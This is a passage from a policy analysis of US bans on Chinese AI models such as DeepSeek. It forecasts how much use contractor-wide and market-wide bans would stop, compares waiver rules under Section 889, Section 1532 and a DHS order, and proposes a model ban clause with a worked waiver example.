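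This forecast would be too optimistic if the defense secretary used the "mission critical functions" ground to excuse whole categories of purchases, much as the intelligence director did in 2020. It would also look too optimistic if auditors found DeepSeek's weights inside ordinary contractor software. If the Pentagon made contractors declare the models behind their products, and spot checks found few false declarations, coverage would probably be near the top of the range.

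### A contractor-wide ban

No law yet bars federal contractors from using Chinese AI outside their federal work. A ban modeled on Part B of Section 889 might stop between an eighth and a half of the use it targeted. Contractors would have stronger reasons to ask for waivers than they did for routers, because replacing an AI model could mean rebuilding a customer service system or coding tool around a different product.

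Many companies would ask for more time, as they did under most earlier bans. Others would argue that no American model of similar quality can run on their own servers, or that the government can't do without their work. The Pentagon's 2020 waiver is a poor guide to how many would succeed because it was limited to low-risk categories and because AI use is probably heavier among software and consulting firms. A range of 10% to 40% allows for some broad waivers without assuming they would excuse most use.

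Detection would be the bigger weakness. The government would rely on contractors' own statements, and such statements from sellers in GSA's online store proved unreliable. Officials would also have to recognize a growing number of renamed models. MacroMicro, an investment research site, puts the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face above 160,000. Large contractors would probably obey, since a false certification can lead to a fraud case, but some may not know which models their software suppliers use.

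Renewals could keep a ban's coverage low for years. If agencies granted one-year waivers and renewed them each year with a probability of 0.8, the average waiver would last five years, while DeepSeek's chatbot has been popular for less than two.

A waiver for the whole Pentagon just before the ban took effect would suggest that even this range was too high. If very few contractors reported Chinese models in their first declarations while OpenRouter's figures for American companies barely moved, many contractors would probably be hiding their use or unaware of it. The forecast would be too low if popular coding tools dropped their Chinese base models, as Cursor is considering, because contractors would then comply without doing anything.

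### A market-wide ban

A ban on everyone's use of Chinese models would probably stop less than half of that use, and perhaps only a twentieth. The government may never try one. In July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. It also reported that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List in 2025, which a source said would effectively cut off American access. That claim is doubtful, because Zhipu was already on the list and Hugging Face could still run its GLM-5.2.

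Traders on prediction markets considered a US ban fairly unlikely. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026), which tracks the betting site Polymarket, showed a 17% chance on July 15. The bet would pay out only if the government acted to stop the general public from getting or using a downloadable model. A similar bet, in Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*, stood at 22%.

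Neither price is strong evidence, because only about $242 had traded in a day in the first market and about $25 in the second. The first price also predates Kimi K3, which revived the debate the next day. However, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither imposed a general ban nor listed any company over distillation. AsiaOne reported that in November officials were discussing disclosure instead. A ban before the end of the year now looks less likely than traders thought in July.

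The scope of a broad ban on foreign AI models would be hard to settle. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Exempting any of these would weaken the ban, while covering them all would invite the free-speech lawsuits that a ban on government purchases avoids. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition, so Americans would also encounter them inside foreign products.

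Security teams, researchers, startups that can't afford American prices, and companies that need time to rebuild would ask for waivers. Even companies that stand to gain from a ban would oppose it. After 179 AI companies wrote to officials against restricting open-weight models, OpenAI and Google joined them. Under that much pressure, officials might well issue a general license for existing users, as Commerce did for Huawei's customers.

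Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* favors tough action against Chinese developers but calls a rushed ban "bound to fail", because the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It proposes publishing test results first, then using the powers used for the nationwide Kaspersky ban to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* instead proposes requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before it can be sold. Such a rule would need fewer waivers, but a Chinese model that passed would stay on the market, so the rule would not serve the aim of reducing dependence on China.

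Limits on hosting would make detection easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of use runs through American hosts and the rest on people's own machines. If officials stop 90% of the hosted use but only 10% of the rest, then d, the overall share of use they stop, is 0.58. If half of the hosted users then download their own copies, d falls to 0.34. Many small users couldn't easily do that, because the largest models need expensive servers, but they might turn to a host abroad.

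The newsletter PolisPandit is more pessimistic about software bans, arguing that bans work best on physical goods and citing the year the TikTok ban went unenforced. The nationwide Kaspersky ban is a counterexample, but antivirus software, unlike a downloaded model, needs constant updates from its maker. A ban on foreign models would probably be more like the TikTok ban in one respect, because many businesses would lose something they already use. An order not to enforce a model ban would leave coverage near zero, apart from companies that avoided the models out of caution. The table's range doesn't account for such an order.

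Coverage could exceed the forecast if, in the first weeks, the large cloud companies removed Chinese models and their customers moved to American ones. A court order blocking the ban, a pause in enforcement, or a surge in American traffic to foreign hosts during those weeks would suggest that coverage will fall short. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would reinforce the ban by cutting off new versions, but it would leave every existing copy in use.

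## Which design features keep a ban on foreign AI models enforceable?

Waiver rules for AI models range from loose to strict. Congress wrote the loosest, in Section 1532. The Pentagon's March 2026 memo on removing Claude was much stricter, though no law required that. Homeland Security wrote a third set when it banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies, which Section 1532 does not cover. In an order dated July 24, 2026, Secretary Markwayne Mullin told those agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and either remove them immediately or request an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not cover the agencies' national security systems. Private companies and individuals may keep using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

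| | Section 889, agency heads | Section 1532 | Pentagon memo on Claude | Homeland Security order on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants | Head of the agency | Defense secretary | The Pentagon's chief information officer alone | CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency |
| Ground | Compelling justification for more time | Research; testing; military or intelligence operations; mission-critical functions | Mission-critical work with no viable alternative | Compelling justification, such as harm to mission-critical work |
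| Term | To August 2021 (Part A) or August 2022 (Part B) at the latest | No limit | None reported | None reported |
| Renewal | None | No rule | No rule reported | No rule reported; requests due within 60 days |
| Plan required | Full inventory and phase-out plan | None | Plan to reduce the risk | Any alternative safeguards |
| Reporting | Congress, within 30 days | None | None reported | None reported |

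The table omits the Director of National Intelligence, who can also waive Section 889. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, *4.2104 Waivers* contains several hundred words of conditions for agency heads but only one sentence on the director. The largest known waivers all came from the director. Strict conditions do little if applicants can get the same waiver elsewhere on easier terms, so a ban on AI models should offer only one way to get a waiver.

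### End dates and renewals

An end date is the simplest way to keep a waiver from becoming permanent. The Pentagon's broad waiver from Part B expired in 2022 after two years because nobody renewed it. The FCC's drone approvals also had an end date, but the FCC removed it.

The Pentagon's own purchasing rules limit waivers even more tightly. Under DFARS's *204.2104 Waivers*, the defense secretary may waive an older ban on certain telecom equipment for a single one-year period. The secretary must first certify to Congress that the military can still carry out the missions involved and that it is already removing the equipment.

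Limiting a waiver to a single term works badly where no substitute exists. Such a limit would have stopped USAID's work in Egypt, for example, without making any Egyptian phone company compliant. A term that is too short also creates paperwork for users who are already replacing the product as fast as they can. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, including from classified systems, so six months is a reasonable first term for most civilian uses of an AI model.

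A ban can make waivers harder to renew each time. If officials approve 80% of renewal requests every time, the average waiver lasts five terms. If the chance of approval instead halves at each renewal, from 80% to 40% to 20% and so on, the average falls to about 2.2 terms.

Officials can make waivers harder to renew by requiring more senior approval or more evidence. Requiring only senior approval might favor large companies, which can reach senior officials more easily than small ones can. Test results for a substitute are harder to obtain by lobbying. Both requirements together would probably work better than either alone, because a senior official with no evidence to examine has little basis for refusing a renewal.

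### Inventories, plans and the office that decides

An inventory shows officials how much use a waiver would excuse, and a phase-out plan gives them dates to check. An agency that granted a Part B waiver had to require both. It also had to attest to Congress that, as far as it knew after looking into it, the waiver would not materially increase the risk to national security.

Lange and Petrov (2020), lawyers at the firm Peckar & Abramson, wrote eight days after Part B took effect that contractors were asking for more time to learn enough to submit a waiver request. A company that keeps good records can list its own AI models, as DoorDash did, but it may have to wait for its suppliers to say what is inside their products. A sensible rule would accept an incomplete inventory with the first request and require the rest within a couple of months.

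Having one office grant all waivers makes decisions more consistent and easier to count. When the Pentagon had no central office for specialty-metals waivers, it failed to tell Congress about one of them. The ban on government use of Chinese drones partly solves this problem. According to SamSearch's *FAR 40.202-6—Waivers*, an agency head who wants to waive the ban needs approval from the White House budget director, who must first consult the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body on supply-chain risks.

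It also matters whether the office that decides on a waiver would benefit from it. Under Section 1532, the defense secretary can waive a ban on the Pentagon's own use. CISA has less of a stake when it judges another agency's request to keep DeepSeek.

The drawback of a single office is delay, which was also a problem with the tariff exclusions. Some users, such as a security team responding to a break-in, cannot wait even a week. The Section 889 rule handled emergencies well. An agency head could skip the advance consultation if consulting first would severely jeopardize critical work, but then had to notify the intelligence director's office and the council within 30 days of the contract award.

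### Registers and reports

Without a publication deadline, outsiders may not learn about a ban for months, let alone its waivers. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek order took nearly three months to become public. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. If the count began on the listed release date, July 24, the window closed on September 22, four weeks before suppliers could read the order. It is unclear whether agencies received the order earlier or how many exceptions CISA has granted.

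The first order under the same 2018 law also involved a delay. The intelligence director issued it against Acronis, a software company, and it took effect on July 11, 2025. The director's office did not publish it until September 18, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports. The order has no end date.

A public register of waivers would let researchers count renewals and let rival suppliers point out substitutes that officials had missed. The main objection is that it could help attackers. If the register showed that an agency screened tax returns with a DeepSeek model, a fraudster could download the same model and practice against it. Publishing the agency, the grounds for the waiver and the dates, while keeping the name of the system confidential, would remove most of that risk. Notices of autonomous weapons waivers already work much like this. For intelligence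 agencies, even the dates may reveal too much, so officials may be able to publish only a yearly total.

Publicity may also lead an official who fears a headline about Chinese AI to refuse a waiver that an agency needs. A register should therefore include refusals and their reasons, so that critics can see waivers that were wrongly refused as well as those that were wrongly granted.

Reports to Congress are most useful when they arrive before a waiver starts, as the law on Russian rocket engines required. But committees will not read thousands of notices, so they could ask for individual notice only of renewals and of waivers that run past their expected end, which the Institute for Law & AI wants reported. They could take yearly totals for everything else.

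### Money, substitutes and testing

Funding for replacements can make it realistic to refuse a waiver, and rural carriers finished more of their projects to replace Huawei equipment once they had the money. For AI models, the money would mainly pay engineers to rebuild and test software. However, a subsidy rewards organizations for having chosen the cheap, banned product, and others may delay replacing theirs in the hope of getting a subsidy too. Limiting the subsidy to small agencies that adopted a model before the ban would reduce both problems.

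An approved list of substitutes would let an official check an applicant's claim that no alternative would work. It would also save time, since security vetting delayed the replacement of Claude far more than installation did. But a list of AI models goes out of date within months, and it favors companies that can afford the vetting. The list would also need to include American models that agencies can run on their own machines, a category in which Chinese models have been strongest.

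Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, told the House select committee on China that weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors push China toward illegitimate methods to keep up (Mahmood, 2026). If he is right, stopping those methods should widen the choice of competitive American models and reduce demand for waivers. The strength of recent Chinese models is a reason not to expect this soon.

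Security testing should not need a waiver, as with security research on Huawei. The House committees recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically, but Section 1532 would require the Pentagon to get a waiver before studying a DeepSeek model.

If a ban exempts testing without firm limits, an agency could call everyday use a test. The ban could require testers to keep the model on an isolated computer, use no real case files, and never train another model on its answers. Officials can check these conditions more easily than they can judge whether a project counts as "research".

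### Defining a banned model

The order on DeepSeek covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which goes further than Section 1532. It very likely includes an American product built by retraining DeepSeek's weights, but it might also include a payroll program whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with their code. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

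Contractors faced a similar problem under the Acronis order. Regulators had not explained what counted as prohibited "use", so contractors were "left to speculate", according to a commentary in the National Law Review. Even a definition that looks precise, such as "any subsidiary or affiliate" in FAR's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, is hard to apply without a public list of those affiliates.

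A better test is whether the product contains a listed model or one made from a listed model's weights. Someone at the supplier had to load those weights, so the company can usually find out. The government would publish the names of banned developers and their models, much as Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed in 2025. Listing developers as well as models would cover new releases before officials updated the list.

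A simple but harsh rule for derivatives would keep any model made from listed weights banned, however much training an American company had added. The rule would cover products such as Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1, and it could discourage American companies from improving Chinese models at all. To soften it, the office that grants waivers could clear individual derivatives after testing, as the Pentagon and Homeland Security now clear foreign routers for the FCC. No test can prove that a model has no hidden flaws, so these clearances should expire too.

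The ban should not cover models whose only connection to a listed model is that they were trained on its answers, because almost every new model may have learned from some text generated by Chinese models. Suppliers could still declare when they deliberately trained on a listed model's answers, which would give officials a record if researchers later found that such training passed on dangerous behavior.

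### Declarations, inventories and audits

Agencies already ask suppliers to declare banned telecom equipment. *TREASURY RFO Deviation Part 40*, part of a rewrite of federal purchasing rules, replaces separate declarations with a single form on security bans. A question about base models would fit on that form and cost the government little. The regulation behind the DeepSeek order, published in the eCFR, includes suppliers "at any tier" in its definition, so the question could also reach the companies that supply a contractor's suppliers.

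Much of the November 2026 work by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China addresses this problem, with recommendations under headings such as "Know What Is Running" and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, limits on Chinese models in federal and other sensitive work, and a standard for where companies get their models. The committees warn that replacing a model can take months, so an inventory is most useful before a ban takes effect. Agencies could then see how many waivers to expect and which suppliers to call first.

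The same information would make a broader ban, such as the No Adversarial AI Act, easier to enforce. Representative John Moolenaar promoted that act again in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Without declarations, agencies would have to look for dozens of model families in software whose makers had never disclosed which models it used.

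Declarations need checks, because some sellers in GSA's online store made false ones. Auditors could pick products at random, ask for training records, and use statistical tests of origin to decide which companies to examine further.

Penalties have to be large when the chance of discovery is small. If a supplier saves $2 million by hiding a banned model and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $20 million for the expected cost to outweigh the saving. If better tests doubled that chance to 20%, a fine above $10 million would be enough. The FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for refusing inspectors, which would deter almost nobody.

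Large penalties can also discourage honest companies from reporting violations they find. Contractors reported the Chinese metal in the F-35, and the Pentagon might never have learned of it otherwise. A supplier that discovers a banned model and reports it within 30 days should therefore pay no penalty and have time to replace it.

### When strict rules backfire

Strict rules can lead users to hide a banned model instead of asking for a waiver, and the DeepSeek order's 60-day window for requesting exceptions seems likely to do this. An agency that learns a year later that a supplier's product contains DeepSeek has apparently missed its chance to ask for an exception. It can either remove the product at once, which may interrupt the agency's work, or keep quiet about it.

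The best design is probably to make first waivers fairly easy to get and renewals much harder. Most users could then keep running the banned model for one waiver term. That risk is tolerable when an agency runs a copy on its own servers but not when the service is hosted in China, so waivers should cover services hosted in China only for security testing.

Strict rules can also lose political support, as the bans on TikTok and Russian rocket engines did. A broad AI ban would face similar pressure from business. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower AI costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

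No waiver clause can force a president to enforce a ban. Congress could make a pause in enforcement more visible by requiring an inspector general to report on compliance whether or not anyone prosecutes violations. It could also let competitors sue to enforce the ban, which the TikTok law did not do, though companies might then use lawsuits to harass rivals. A ban limited to federal systems and federal work has less need for these measures, because an agency can enforce it by refusing to buy products or services that violate it.

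### A short model clause

The following clause covers federal agencies and work done for them:

1. No agency may use a listed AI model, or any model made by copying, compressing, merging or further training one. Contractors may not use such a model on federal work.
2. The Federal Acquisition Security Council publishes the list of developers and models and updates it every three months.
3. Every supplier declares the models in its product and the models they started from. A supplier that corrects an honest mistake within 30 days of finding it pays no penalty.
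4. An agency may test a listed model without a waiver, on an isolated computer and without real case data. It may not train another model on the results.
5. CISA may grant a waiver for up to six months if no approved substitute can do the work in time. The agency must list every copy it knows of and give a dated plan for replacing them. No waiver may cover a service that sends data to the developer.
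6. The White House budget director may renew a waiver for up to six months at a time. The agency must show that it followed its plan or met a new obstacle, and Congress must receive 30 days' notice.
7. CISA publishes the agency, ground and dates of each waiver, and the number and reasons of refusals. It keeps the details of the system confidential.
8. When a waiver ends, the agency deletes every copy and confirms this in writing.

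CISA handles civilian cybersecurity, so Congress would have to name a different office for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. An emergency rule like the one under Section 889 would also be worth adding.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a civilian agency uses a tool from an American supplier to sort letters from people claiming benefits. The supplier made the tool by retraining a listed Chinese open-weight model, and the tool runs on two of the agency's own servers. The ban takes effect on January 1, and the agency asks to keep the tool for 12 months.

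The supplier has declared the base model, so the retrained version can be identified as a derivative. Clause 1 bans derivatives, so nobody has to argue about whether the retrained version is American. The testing exemption doesn't apply because the tool handles real claims. The agency lists the two servers and a backup copy, and says it wants 12 months because its contract with the supplier ends in December.

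CISA finds that the contract date does not justify keeping a banned model, but accepts that the agency needs time to test a substitute, since a wrongly sorted letter could delay someone's payment. It gives the agency six months, until June 30, and requires it to block the servers from the internet. The agency plans to test two approved American models on old letters by the end of February, rebuild the tool by April, and run the old and new versions side by side in May. The public register lists the agency's name, the reason for the waiver and the end date, but not which letters the tool sorts.

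In May the new version sorts English letters well but misfiles a fifth of the Spanish ones. The agency sends the budget director its test results and asks for four more months for the Spanish letters only. The director approves the narrower request, Congress gets its notice by June 1, and English letters move to the new tool on June 30. The agency finishes on October 31, two months sooner than it first asked for, and deletes all three copies.

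If the same tool belonged to the Pentagon and used DeepSeek's weights, the defense secretary could call the work mission-critical under Section 1532 and approve all 12 months, or set no end date, without seeing a plan. Under the model clause, if the agency had tested nothing by May, the budget director would have no grounds to renew the waiver. The agency would have to switch the tool off on June 30, and its staff would sort the letters by hand until a replacement was ready.
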